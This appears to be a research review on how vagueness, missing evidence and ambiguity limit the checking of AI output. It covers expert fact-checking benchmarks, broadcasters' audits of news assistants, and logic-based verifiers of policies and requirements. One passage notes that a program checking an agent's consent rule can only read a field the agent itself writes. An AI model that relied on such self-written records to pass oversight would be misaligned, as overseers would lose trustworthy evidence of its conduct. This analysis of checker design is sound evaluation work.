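Unlike a clinical note, which a reviewer can check against a transcript, an answer about politics has no single document behind it, and political news is full of vague words such as "most", "major" and "serious". In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts judged claims from such answers one at a time and often disagreed. Their disagreement is better evidence for the pervasive-barrier view than the evidence from courts or hospitals.

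All five researchers belong to Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and two also hold posts at Stanford and the University of Washington. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), the news anchor Campbell Brown, who later ran news at Meta, raised $3 million to help start it. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the method the study tested.

### What counts as false

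NewsBench contains 3,135 questions about politics and current events. Nearly half come from forums and social media, experts wrote another 750, and the rest are synthetic questions that fill gaps. An AI model lists every potentially checkable claim in a chatbot's answer. A filter then drops any claim that makes no sense on its own, is not specific enough to verify, combines several assertions or distorts the answer. This filter, like the one Seo and colleagues used, probably removes the vaguest sentences before any person sees them.

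In the part of the study that tested the method, specialists with fact-checking experience judged each claim. They had the user's question, the whole answer and the date the chatbot wrote it, and they looked for evidence themselves. They marked a claim "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicted it and marked everything else "true", including ambiguous claims and claims on which informed people legitimately disagree. At least two experts judged each claim in the final test, and a more senior expert settled any disagreement.

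Under this rule, "true" means little more than "not clearly wrong", so the rate of false claims mostly reflects clear-cut errors. In the Japanese rumour study, 29 per cent of claims lacked enough information for a verdict, and most of those would presumably have counted as true here. The rule also makes vague claims even less likely to be marked false.

### Low agreement between the experts

Agreement was low even with this lenient rule, which should make agreement easier by giving borderline claims a default verdict. Alpha was 0.47 on about 200 claims that the researchers used to develop the method, and 0.39 on about 300 held-out claims. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.36 to 0.58 and from 0.26 to 0.51, so the drop may be due to chance. Both figures are well below Forum AI's own target of at least 0.67, given in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues,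 2026). Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues treat persistent disagreement as a sign that a definition is ambiguous or that a rating scale divides the cases in the wrong places.

It is harder to say how often experts would disagree about ordinary answers. Supported claims greatly outnumber unsupported ones there, so Wilde and colleagues raised the share of unsupported claims in the held-out set to 20 per cent. At that share, an alpha of 0.39 means that two experts disagreed on roughly 19 per cent of the claims. The rate for ordinary answers depends on which claims they disagreed on, and the researchers don't report this.

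Two invented cases show how much it matters. Suppose two experts judge 300 claims, of which 60 are unsupported.

| | Even spread of disputes | Disputes only about unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Splits among the 60 unsupported claims | 30 | 42 |
| Splits among the 240 supported claims | 28 | 0 |
| Alpha | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Splits per 1,000 ordinary claims, 30 of them unsupported | about 128 | 21 |

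Alpha is almost the same in both columns, but the experts would disagree on about 13 per cent of ordinary claims in one and 2 per cent in the other. If the true figure is near 13 per cent, an answer with 14 claims would usually contain at least one that two experts judge differently. If it is near 2 per cent, almost all of the experts' disagreements are about claims that were already suspect.

### Disputes over how strictly to apply a standard

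Wilde and colleagues conclude from the experts' written reasons that most of the disagreements were over how strictly to apply the standard, not over the facts. Their example is a claim that, as of 11 May 2026, "most states openly say" that the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. They say reasonable experts may disagree about whether the evidence is good enough for "most states".

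This sounds like a textbook borderline claim, but vagueness may not be the main difficulty. If a count showed that 102 of the UN's 193 members had said this openly, the claim would be borderline. Without a count, the experts have to guess from a handful of speeches and votes, and what they lack is evidence. ("Openly" and "serious" are vague too, and a count would have to settle both before anyone could start.)

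The instructions may also conflict. Experts are told to judge whether the available evidence supports a claim, but to mark it "false" only if the evidence contradicts it. When the evidence does neither, one expert may reject the claim for lack of support while another passes it because nothing contradicts it.

Another claim in the paper depends on the word "all", which is not vague. A chatbot wrote that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A single remaining restriction makes that false, yet the experts had marked it true. They may have missed the remaining restrictions, or they may have thought the claim was close enough. If they thought it was close enough, they were acting like a checker who accepts 198 for 197.9, but here the difference could matter a great deal to the reader.

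A dispute over strictness can therefore be about what a vague word covers, how much evidence a claim needs, or how much inaccuracy to allow. Only a dispute over the word makes the claim borderline. Wilde and colleagues do not report how many disputes were over strictness, let alone how many were of each kind. The experts also searched separately, so some may have disagreed because they found different sources. The borderline share could also be higher than 19 per cent, because two experts can give a borderline claim the same verdict by chance.

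Still, this result gives the barrier view some support. The experts disagreed on about one claim in five, even though the researchers had filtered out unspecific claims and given ambiguous ones a default verdict. Russell's remark about the penumbra explains why a default can't remove every dispute. The experts must still decide whether a claim is clearly contradicted or merely doubtful, and the line between the two is also vague.

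### Whether written procedures matter more than the word

The same researchers got much better agreement on a vaguer question, whether an answer is politically neutral. Two experts reached an alpha of 0.72 on about 160 held-out answers. They followed a flowchart instead of relying on their own sense of "neutral". They first sorted the user's question into a category, such as factual, loaded or normative, and then applied the rules for that category.

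When a user asks for the case for one side, the chatbot passes if it argues that case and fails if it refuses to engage. If a question rests on a false premise, the chatbot must correct the premise without overcorrecting. A question about what a government should do calls for a balanced answer. For each rule, Goldfarb and colleagues provide examples of answers that pass and fail, and tests in which the expert substitutes or removes words. The flowchart ends in a verdict of "approximate neutrality" because the researchers accept that no set of rules fully settles what neutrality is.

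Part of the gap between the alphas of 0.72 for neutrality and 0.39 for factual claims comes from the mix of verdicts, so the gap alone doesn't show that written procedures matter more than the vagueness of the word. Alpha, like kappa, depends on that mix. About 100 of the 160 answers apparently failed the neutrality test, since that is how many went on to a further test for left or right lean. With this mix, an alpha of 0.72 means that the experts split on about 13 per cent of the answers. The same rate of disagreement on the factual claims would have given an alpha of about 0.59, so the mix of verdicts accounts for about 0.13 of the gap of 0.33. The remaining 0.20 may reflect the flowchart, the greater difficulty of finding evidence about facts, or both.

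A third task, classifying the sources that chatbots cite, gives more direct evidence of the procedure's effect. After Wilde and colleagues refined the guidelines, alpha on the development set rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Experts who had not helped write the guidelines then reached an alpha of 0.83 on a new set. The researchers did not run the neutrality test with and without the flowchart, or give the fact-checkers a comparably detailed procedure, so nobody knows how high agreement on facts could go.

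A detailed procedure can also produce agreement by settling in advance a question that people outside the panel still dispute. Experts flag citations to state-controlled media, and the guidelines class Al Jazeera as state-controlled but the BBC as state-funded and independent. Two experts who follow the list will agree about Al Jazeera, but their agreement won't help a reader who rejects the list. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about where they draw their lines, but the full flowcharts are proprietary, so it is difficult for outsiders to dispute those lines in any detail.

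For "most states", a rule could require official statements from at least 97 of the 193 members. That would settle what "most" means, but somebody would still have to collect the statements.

### Claims that the AI judge rejected and the experts passed

Having experts check every answer would cost too much, so the researchers built an AI agent to judge the claims, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with web search. Its labels matched the experts' final labels only moderately well (macro-F1 of 0.69), and when they differed, it had usually rejected a claim that the experts accepted.

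Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 of these rejected claims and found that in 60 per cent of them either the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in a specific way. Including the flags that the experts had accepted from the start, Wilde and colleagues estimated that roughly 85 per cent of all flags were correct or defensible. These two percentages imply that the experts had originally confirmed about 62 per cent of the flags, the review upheld or partly excused another 23 per cent, and 15 per cent were wrong.

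The 60 per cent figure includes both errors that the experts had missed and claims that were open to argument. It is therefore unclear whether the low agreement between experts came largely from oversight or from ambiguity, which would be closer to what the barrier view predicts. The claim about Iran shows that at least some of these cases were errors that experts missed or forgave.

The AI judge then scored all the answers from four chatbots, as they stood in May 2026.

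| Chatbot | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes these answers as "expert-judged". Experts set the standards and supplied the labels used to calibrate the judge, but they did not read the roughly 12,500 answers.

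The chatbots' false-claim rates of 1 to 4 per cent are low compared with the rate at which experts may disagree, so the cut-off between "true" and "false" affects the results a good deal. If a stricter panel moved two more claims in every hundred from "true" to "false" for each chatbot, ChatGPT's rate would rise from 0.85 to 2.85 per cent and Claude's from 4.30 to 6.30. The order would stay the same, but Claude's rate would be about twice ChatGPT's instead of about five times. A panel might also move more claims for one chatbot than for another, because some chatbots use vague words like "most" more often.

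### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists rate whole answers instead of single claims. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages. They took the questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and did not choose them to provoke errors. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

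271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written each one. For each criterion they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 per cent had at least one issue of any size.

The assistants date from May and June 2025, and their makers have since replaced several of the models. But a Polish repetition of the study, described in Markowska (2026), *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, gave similar results. The share of the BBC's own answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since its study six months earlier.

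The percentages below come from the raw counts in the EBU's appendix. The EBU's headline accuracy figure of 20 per cent combines general accuracy with the accuracy of quotations.

| Criterion | Significant problem | Minor problem | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31.3% | 24.8% | 1.6% |
| Accuracy | 17.1% | 31.0% | 1.5% |
| Direct quotations (1,053 answers that contained any) | 12.2% | 27.6% | 4.8% |
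| Enough context for a non-expert | 13.9% | 31.0% | 1.0% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6.5% | 17.5% | 4.5% |
| Opinion wrongly attributed to the broadcaster (2,221 answers that used its content) | 6.3% | 13.7% | 3.3% |

### Which of these problems are clear-cut

Most sourcing problems look clear-cut. Some assistants invented links, and others cited pages that did not contain the claim. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42 per cent of its answers. These roughly 280 answers make up a third of all the significant sourcing problems in the study, and a program can find them by searching for "http". The request to use the broadcaster's sources may have made sourcing worse, since Gemini often attributed a claim to the broadcaster and then linked to another source or to nothing. Checkers need judgement only to decide whether a source was suitable. Journalists objected to Reddit threads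 and to a company's own marketing, and colleagues could disagree with some of those objections.

Accuracy errors are mostly clear-cut too. Three assistants named Francis as Pope after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but Czech law does not regulate it. Misquotations are even easier to check, because anyone with the article can see the difference. Perplexity quoted a union leader as complaining of "drastic pay reductions" when the BBC had quoted her as saying "savage pay cuts". A few paraphrases are harder to judge. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" where the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster thought this difference was important, but another newsroom might have accepted the paraphrase.

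The last three rows of the table cover framing, where judgements are much more open to dispute. Whether an answer has enough context depends on what a non-expert needs, which is a matter of judgement. A Dutch journalist objected to the phrase "positive steps" in an answer about climate change because some people would call the same measures inadequate or harmful. Some framing errors are plain, though. One answer listed the Swedish broadcaster among Orbán's critics, when it had only reported what critics said. In an answer about extreme weather, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 events "analysed" in 2024. Researchers had studied only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29.

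45 per cent of answers had a significant problem and 31 per cent had a significant problem with sourcing, so about 14 per cent had significant problems only with accuracy or framing. The share with a framing problem alone must be smaller.

Vague words in the question did not reliably make an answer worse. Not counting sourcing problems, 40 per cent of the answers about whether Orbán is a dictator had significant problems, compared with 47 per cent of those about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Although the death toll is a number, it kept changing, and the assistants mixed up reports from different days.

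Strictness affects the broadcasters' figures as well. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26 per cent at one broadcaster to 67 per cent at another, and the share with significant problems of context ranged from 4 to 24 per cent. Each broadcaster rated only the answers it had generated, mostly in its own language, so these ranges reflect differences in both the quality of the answers and how strictly the journalists marked them. The EBU gave the journalists written definitions and worked examples, but thinks that differences in interpretation probably remained. Project teams also checked every problem that a journalist had called significant, but did not check the minor ones in the same way.

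The line between minor and significant problems matters most for framing. If a tenth of the minor problems were counted as significant, the number of significant problems would rise by about 8 per cent for sourcing, 18 per cent for accuracy, 22 per cent for context and 27 per cent for opinion presented as fact.

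## Regulations an AI agent must obey, and sentences translated into logic

Suppose a regulator requires financial firms to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, and a firm uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to deal with its clients. Checking the deadline is arithmetic on two dates and a holiday calendar. "Material" is a judgement criterion, because no fixed procedure can apply the word to every case. Anyone who checks the agent has to consider both the deadline and whether the conflict is material each time the agent acts.

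Rhodes (2026) uses this example in *Not Self-Decidable* to show that the two possible mix-ups have different consequences. If the firm leaves "material" to a simple program, the program may pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the firm gets a certificate for something nobody assessed. If the firm asks a language model to judge the deadline, it pays for a model to compare two dates. The firm can see that unnecessary expense on its bill, but the false certificate looks the same as a valid one.

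So someone has to decide which conditions a program can settle. A person could sort a short rulebook by hand, but American federal regulations contain over a million binding restrictions. Rhodes, who works at Confidential Core AI, tested whether language models could do the sorting.

### Sorting 832 conditions

Rhodes took 832 conditions from six sources. For the regulations and the agent rules, a language model first split each rule into its separate conditions, for example separating a deadline from the requirement that something be "material". Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) then labelled each condition as checkable by a fixed procedure or as needing judgement. Repeating the labelling with different instructions and wordings produced about 22,000 labels.

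| Source | Conditions | Share on which the four models split |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 175 | 65% |
| Guidance from FINRA, the US brokers' regulator | 56 | 52% |
| Rules for a working credit agent | 73 | 33% |
| Invented rules | 328 | 23% |
| Instructions chosen because a program can test them | 120 | 0% |

The remaining 80 were open-ended tasks that clearly need a judge. Agreement scores between pairs of models ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases at both ends, but from 0.20 to 0.50 on the 231 conditions from the EU and FINRA.

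Rhodes counts a split whenever one of the four models dissents, so the percentages depend on the number of models. With three models, the figure for the EU AI Act was 54 per cent.

Rhodes also needed reference labels to measure the models against for the 231 regulatory conditions. A language model assigned these labels too, marking 78 conditions as needing judgement and 153 as checkable.

### Why the splits are weak evidence of vagueness

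The models were classifying the condition, not judging whether any action met it. Two compliance officers could disagree on whether "notify the client promptly" needs judgement and still agree on whether each actual letter was sent promptly.

Much of the disagreement was about where to put the cut-off. GPT-4o labelled 41 of the 231 regulatory conditions checkable, and Llama labelled 145. They disagreed about 108 conditions, and Llama chose "checkable" for 106 of them. Their kappa was 0.20, the lowest of any pair. The models seem to have ranked the conditions similarly by how mechanical they were, but set different thresholds for "checkable", much like the graders in *SimInter* who split over "supported" and "partially supported". The vague boundary here is between interpreting a rule and applying it, and it comes from Rhodes's instructions, not from EU law.

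On the credit agent's rules, GPT-4o became more permissive than Llama. It labelled 62 of the 73 conditions as checkable, while Llama labelled 48. Rhodes suggests agent rules look mechanical because they mention database fields with names like "customer_consent_logged".

Longer instructions with eight worked examples reduced the share of conditions on which the models disagreed from 65 to 34 per cent for the EU AI Act and from 52 to 32 per cent for FINRA. The regulations hadn't changed, so between a third and a half of the disagreement came from how the models understood the task. But of the 71 conditions on which the models became unanimous with the longer instructions, they matched the reference label on only 41, or 58 per cent. With eight different but equally correct examples, the figure was 76 per cent. Labelling everything "checkable" would have scored about 75 per cent on the original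 71.

Rhodes thinks the splits are mostly errors rather than signs of unclear conditions, because the models contradicted one another confidently instead of hedging. But the instructions forbade hedging, so the models would have looked confident either way. The rewording test is better evidence for Rhodes's view. When Rhodes added neutral words around a condition, Opus changed its label on 33 per cent of the disputed conditions and 5 per cent of the undisputed ones, and GPT-4o on 44 and 7 per cent. Llama did not fit the pattern, with 20 and 27 per cent. Still, a person who found a condition borderline might also change their answer when it was reworded. Rhodes concedes that reasonable people would disagree about some of the disputed conditions.

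Finding out how many would require several people to label the same conditions. Rhodes had one person sort 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' labels, and that person put 20 in the checkable group. This provides reference labels that no model produced, but one person's labels can't show how often competent people disagree.

### Needing judgement and being borderline

Even if the reference labels were perfect, the 78 conditions out of 231 would show that a third of the conditions need judgement, not that a third of regulatory checks are borderline, because the judgement may be easy. Every compliance officer will call a conflict material if a broker recommends shares in a company that his wife owns, and immaterial if his pension fund holds a few of the shares along with thousands of others. "Material" is hard to apply only in cases in between, such as when the broker's brother-in-law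 is a middle manager at the company.

The share of borderline cases depends on what the agents do. It could be tiny if nearly all conflicts are either serious or trivial, and large if firms arrange their affairs to fall close to the limit. The study does not estimate this share, because nobody in it judged real disclosures.

Conversely, a condition that is checkable in principle can be impossible to check in practice. One rule forbids the credit agent from setting "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program could read that field, but because the agent writes it, the program would only show what the agent had recorded. Making every word in the rule exact would not fix this lack of trustworthy evidence.

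Rhodes's proposed remedy is to let a program enforce a condition only after the program has passed tests. The program must read records that the agent cannot write, and its verdict must change when those records change but not when someone merely rewords them. All four models had labelled 41 of the 73 agent conditions checkable, but the rulebook's owner graded 7 of those as not checkable. The tests passed 20 conditions, 3 of them wrongly, so they were right 85 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for unanimity among the models alone. They also left 32 of the 49 checkable conditions to a judge.

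### Checking by translation into logic

Rhodes's tests illustrate a trade-off that every cautious checker faces between accepting false claims and refusing good ones. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, so it can be sound by refusing everything. A soundness figure therefore means little without the share of good claims that the checker refuses.

The trade-off is easiest to measure in systems that translate text into logic. A language model turns a policy into formulas and a chatbot's answer into another formula. A program called a solver then tests whether the answer follows from the policy. The solver's verdict is a proof if the formulas faithfully represent the text, so the weak point is the translation.

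Amazon sells such a system, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that run chatbots. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The figures here come from a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues. Nearly all of these researchers work for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

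Their example is a park with a $50 entrance fee, a low-season rate of 75 per cent, a discount for seniors, a processing fee, a tax, and credits that visitors can buy for 60 cents and spend as a dollar. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in low season, and the chatbot says no. She would pay $35.75 without credits, but only $35.34 if she buys 15 credits, so she can get in. The solver finds both possibilities and reports that the chatbot's answer is consistent with the policy but does not follow from it. Two Claude models that judged the answer directly accepted it.

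AWS lists seven possible results. The system counts an answer as verified only if the result is "valid".

| Result | When the system gives it |
|---|---|
| Valid | The answer follows from the policy |
| Invalid | The answer contradicts the policy |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be true or false, often because it leaves out a condition |
| Impossible | The facts assumed in the answer contradict the policy |
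| Translation ambiguous | Translations of the answer disagree too much |
| No translation | The formal policy has no terms for what the answer contains |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |

Language models translate each answer three times, and by default all three translations have to agree. If they don't, the system returns the fifth result rather than a verdict that might be wrong, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*.

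### How often Amazon's checker is right, and what it refuses

The advertised figure is "over 99 per cent soundness". An and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, for a total of 1,689 decisions. It accepted 10 wrong answers, or 0.6 per cent of all decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4 per cent. But it accepted only 179 answers in total. A user who sees "valid" wants to know what share of accepted answers were right, and that was 169 out of 179, or 94.4 per cent.

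An and colleagues say they chose their measure because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to be wrongly approved. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, since a checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent.

The system refused 962 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 85 per cent. When the researchers ran it with a single translation, it refused 814. Requiring three translations to agree therefore added an estimated 148 refusals, roughly 15 per cent of the total, and prevented 17 wrong acceptances. The other refusals would have happened anyway, for reasons such as a badly translated policy or a missing term.

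Even the 15 per cent is not all due to unclear answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that vague or incomplete descriptions of the terms in the formal policy lead to "translation ambiguous" results. If two terms in the policy overlap in meaning, translators may choose different ones even when the chatbot's sentence is clear. An and colleagues found that only about 25 per cent of "translation ambiguous" answers became valid within five rounds of rewriting, compared with 69 per cent of "satisfiable" ones, where the solver could identify the missing condition.

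Driving law poses a similar problem for *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that translates text into a logic of events over time. The paper identifies the lack of suitable basic terms as the main limit on translating those laws.

Nobody had corrected the policies in Amazon's main test by hand. In a smaller test, people spent several hours correcting the formal version of Ryanair's refund policy. Before the corrections, the system accepted 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 incorrect ones. Afterwards it accepted none of the incorrect answers and 20 of the correct ones, which is still fewer than half. With only 20 acceptances, the true share of accepted answers that are incorrect could still be as high as 14 per cent. About a third of the tests were new to the people who had made the corrections.

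Some corrections concerned unclear wording. The policy offers a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim one, or what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. The airline can settle both questions by choosing an answer. Other corrections concerned exceptions. An early sentence denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later one grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The software had treated the early sentence as having no exceptions, so it labelled a correct answer about denied boarding "impossible".

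The three translations guard against misreading the chatbot's answer, but not against ambiguity in the policy, because all three use the same formal version of the policy. If the software picks the wrong reading of the refund rule without alerting anyone, every later verdict will use that reading.

### One sentence with two translations

VERIMED, a research system for medical-device software, looks for vagueness in the rules themselves. It translates each requirement into logic five times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and uses a solver to test whether the translations are equivalent. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports its use on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine.

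One of the requirements sets a limit on air in the bloodstream. If the flow through a sensor is "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min", the limit is 0.2 mL. The next requirement sets a limit of 0.3 mL for a flow of 200 to 400. Let *f* be the flow. Two reasonable translations of the first requirement are:

- if 0 ≤ *f* ≤ 200, then the limit is 0.2 mL
- if 0 ≤ *f* < 200, then the limit is 0.2 mL

The solver looks for a situation that one formula allows and the other forbids. It finds a flow of exactly 200 with a limit of 0.3 mL, which violates the formula with "≤ 200" but not the one with "< 200". The translations are not equivalent, so VERIMED flags the requirement.

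Suppose a chatbot tells a technician that 0.25 mL of air at a flow of 200 does not exceed the limit. The answer is false if 200 belongs to the lower range and true if it belongs only to the upper range. If 200 belongs to both, the machine has two limits at once. More measurements will not settle the question, because the flow and the amount of air are already known exactly.

VERIMED gives the model the case it found, and the model rewrites the requirements. The first requirement now covers flows from 0 to 200 mL/min inclusive, and the second covers flows above 200. All five translations then agree, and the answer about 0.25 mL is false. The rewrite is also the more cautious choice, since a lower limit catches smaller amounts of air. An engineer still has to approve it, because it may not match what the machine's designers intended.

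### Twelve unclear requirements, none of them about degree

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, or 19 per cent. It flagged none after the rewriting. Hall and Eiers print the original and rewritten versions of all 12, so readers can see what was wrong with them.

Three of the 12 rewrites were about whether a range includes its endpoints. Two were of sentences that mentioned "permissible limits" without giving them. Others were of sentences that left open what follows from an event, for instance whether a pump that "stops automatically" must also stay stopped. These sentences are ambiguous or underspecified, and a few extra words make their meaning clear. None of the rewrites had to fix the boundary of a word of degree such as "high" or "severe".

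Translations of a rewritten requirement can agree even when the rewrite is wrong. One requirement originally had a pump deliver a drug "at the set rate or set volume", but the rewritten version requires "exactly the set rate" and omits the option of a set volume. The translations agree partly because the sentence now contains less. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they do not directly measure whether the formulas match what the requirements mean.

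For the same reason, the study can't show how often VERIMED is right when it accepts an answer. In a test with 65 questions about what the machine must do, the solver accepted 55 per cent of answers when the model received no feedback and 98.5 per cent when it received the solver's counterexamples. Hall and Eiers call this share accuracy, but the solver relied on the same translated requirements throughout. They also planted one fault in each of the 64 requirements, and the system detected 63 of them.

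### Accepting any legitimate reading

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) treats a sentence with two readings differently, accepting a translation that matches either one. The system checks whether a language model has correctly translated an English sentence into first-order logic, a standard formal language with symbols for "every" (∀) and "some" (∃). It derives the possible readings with a hand-built grammar of English instead of asking another model, then uses a solver to check whether the translation is equivalent to any of them.

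"Every student read a book" has two:

- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y))): each student read some book or other
- ∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y))): there is one book that all of them read

The system would certify either translation. That is sensible for judging the translator, who has made no mistake. But someone who wants to know whether the students all read the same book would get different answers from the two certified formulas.

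This leniency explains nearly all the recorded errors. FOL-Proof made no errors on 2,000 difficult sentence pairs written for the study, or on deliberate one-step mistakes in two older test sets. It then checked 3,000 translations by three small language models and accepted about 702, of which 692 (98.6 per cent) matched the reference. Five of the other ten gave a legitimate reading that differed from the reference. The remaining five came from sentences of the form "Some nurses are not tired", which the grammar also allows to mean that no nurse is tired, though hardly any speaker would mean that.

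FOL-Proof's other verdicts are "not derivable" (no reading matches), "invalid candidate" (the formula is malformed) and "abstain". It abstains when the grammar cannot handle a construction or when a sentence has too many possible readings to search. On the ProofWriter test set, it abstained on 22 per cent of the correct translations for these reasons, not because of vague words.

Clark and Katz also had a program answer logic puzzles only when FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. The program made no mistakes on three test sets, but it answered only 25.5, 70.2 and 56.7 per cent of the questions. On ProofWriter, where it answered the smallest share, it would have answered about 90 per cent of the questions if it had accepted the first translation that ran, and got 85 per cent of those right. A single uncertified premise blocks a whole puzzle, just as a single borderline claim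 can stop a checker from passing a whole report. The program's perfect accuracy also comes from puzzles in simple English, and Clark and Katz say their system covers only a controlled part of the language.

| Checker and test | Right when it accepts | What it refuses | How much is due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, uncorrected policies | 94.4% | 85% of correct answers | Disagreeing translations add about 15% of the refusals |
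| Automated Reasoning checks, corrected airline policy | 20 out of 20 | 55% of correct answers | People had already settled the unclear rules |
| FOL-Proof, as a gate for puzzles | 100% | 30 to 75% of questions | Causes are mistranslation, grammar and search limits |
| VERIMED, dialysis requirements | Not measured | 19% of requirements before rewriting, none after | Nearly all, but no words of degree |

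### Where the vague words go

Translation into logic can hide vague words, so this table doesn't show that they are rare in rules. One of the 12 dialysis requirements stated that the machine must bypass the filter if the concentration of the dialysis fluid "is incorrect". Five translations differed on what "bypass" involves, and the rewrite settled that. The rewritten sentence still begins "If the DF concentration is incorrect", but gives no figures for what counts as incorrect. The translations agree because each can treat "incorrect" as a single yes-or-no condition, and the solver doesn't need a definition of its boundary.

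The same thing happens in one of the test questions, which says only that the patient's blood pressure "has dropped". The right answer is to give saline and close the arterial access. The logic from the drop to the saline is exact, but a fall of one point is also a drop, and somebody has to decide whether it counts.

The disclosure rule would work the same way. Its formula would contain a yes-or-no variable for "material". The solver could check the three business days and every consequence of the rule without error, but the verdict would still depend on how a person or program had set that variable.

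## How to estimate the share of borderline claims

None of the six cases shows what share of high-stakes claims are borderline. The usual shortcut is to have several checkers judge the same claims and count each disagreement as a sign of vagueness, which can give a figure that is too high or too low. Checkers also disagree because of mistakes, missing evidence and claims that can be read two ways, which raises the figure, and they sometimes agree about a borderline claim by chance, which lowers it.

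### Fact-checking desks that rated the same claims

Lim (2018) compared the ratings that two American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker, gave to statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Her sample was 1,178 articles from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post, according to *Matching claims appendix* (Lee and colleagues, 2023). According to the summary in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), both had checked only about 10 per cent of the statements. They agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but agreed less often on statements in the ambiguous middle of the scale.

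The disagreement is where one would expect vague claims to be, which seems to support the shortcut, but the desks may instead have used the middle of the scale differently. Poynter (2017), discussing a preliminary version of Lim's study, noted that assigning a rating is an editorial method rather than a scientific one, and that editors' judgement may shift over time.

Lee and colleagues then compared nearly seven years of fact-checks from Snopes and PolitiFact. A program matched claims with similar wording and found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The two sites gave 521 of them the same rating and 228 (30.4 per cent) different ones. The researchers went through the 228 by hand to find out why the ratings differed.

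| Why the ratings differed | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "Satire" | 98 | |
| The desks focused on different things | 59 | Both found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21 per cent pay rise. Snopes chose "False", and PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because office budgets had risen |
| The claims were not quite the same | 57 | "Five people died" in the Capitol riot (true) and "only one person died" that day (false) |
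| One desk checked earlier | 13 | Snopes called a claim about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine "Unproven", and PolitiFact called it "False" three days later |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 | Ben Carson's remark about voter fraud |

Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American. So even the single contradiction arose because "anyone" could be read in two ways, not because of a word of degree.

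Still, a few disputes over cut-offs could be hidden in the two largest groups. When Lee and colleagues also merged "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False", 193 of the 228 pairs still differed. In the other 35, the desks were on the same side and differed only in degree. One example is the claim about the congressional pay rise, which is plainly false. The vague expression there is "Mostly False", from PolitiFact's scale. A rating scale with words like "mostly" can create borderline verdicts on claims that are not borderline.

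The near-total agreement might not carry over to AI output, because fact-checkers choose which claims to check and mostly choose false ones. Only 11 per cent of PolitiFact's verdicts in the study were "True" or "Mostly True".

### What goes with disagreement

In *AMBIFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) tried to explain disagreement statistically. They started with yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Crowd workers turned the questions into statements and judged them against Wikipedia passages. Two people judged each passage, and three more judged it if either of the first two thought it supported or refuted the statement. Alpha for these verdicts was 0.49.

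The researchers then examined 384 pairs of statement and passage and recorded what kind of inference each verdict depended on. A single linguist labelled nearly all of the pairs. The figures below show how much lower the agreement score was when each kind of inference was present, after adjusting for text length and a few other factors.

| What the verdict depended on | Change in agreement | Example |
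|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −0.65 | "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK" |
| Underspecification | −0.61 | "You cannot have a skunk as a pet", where the passage says only that it is legal in Britain |
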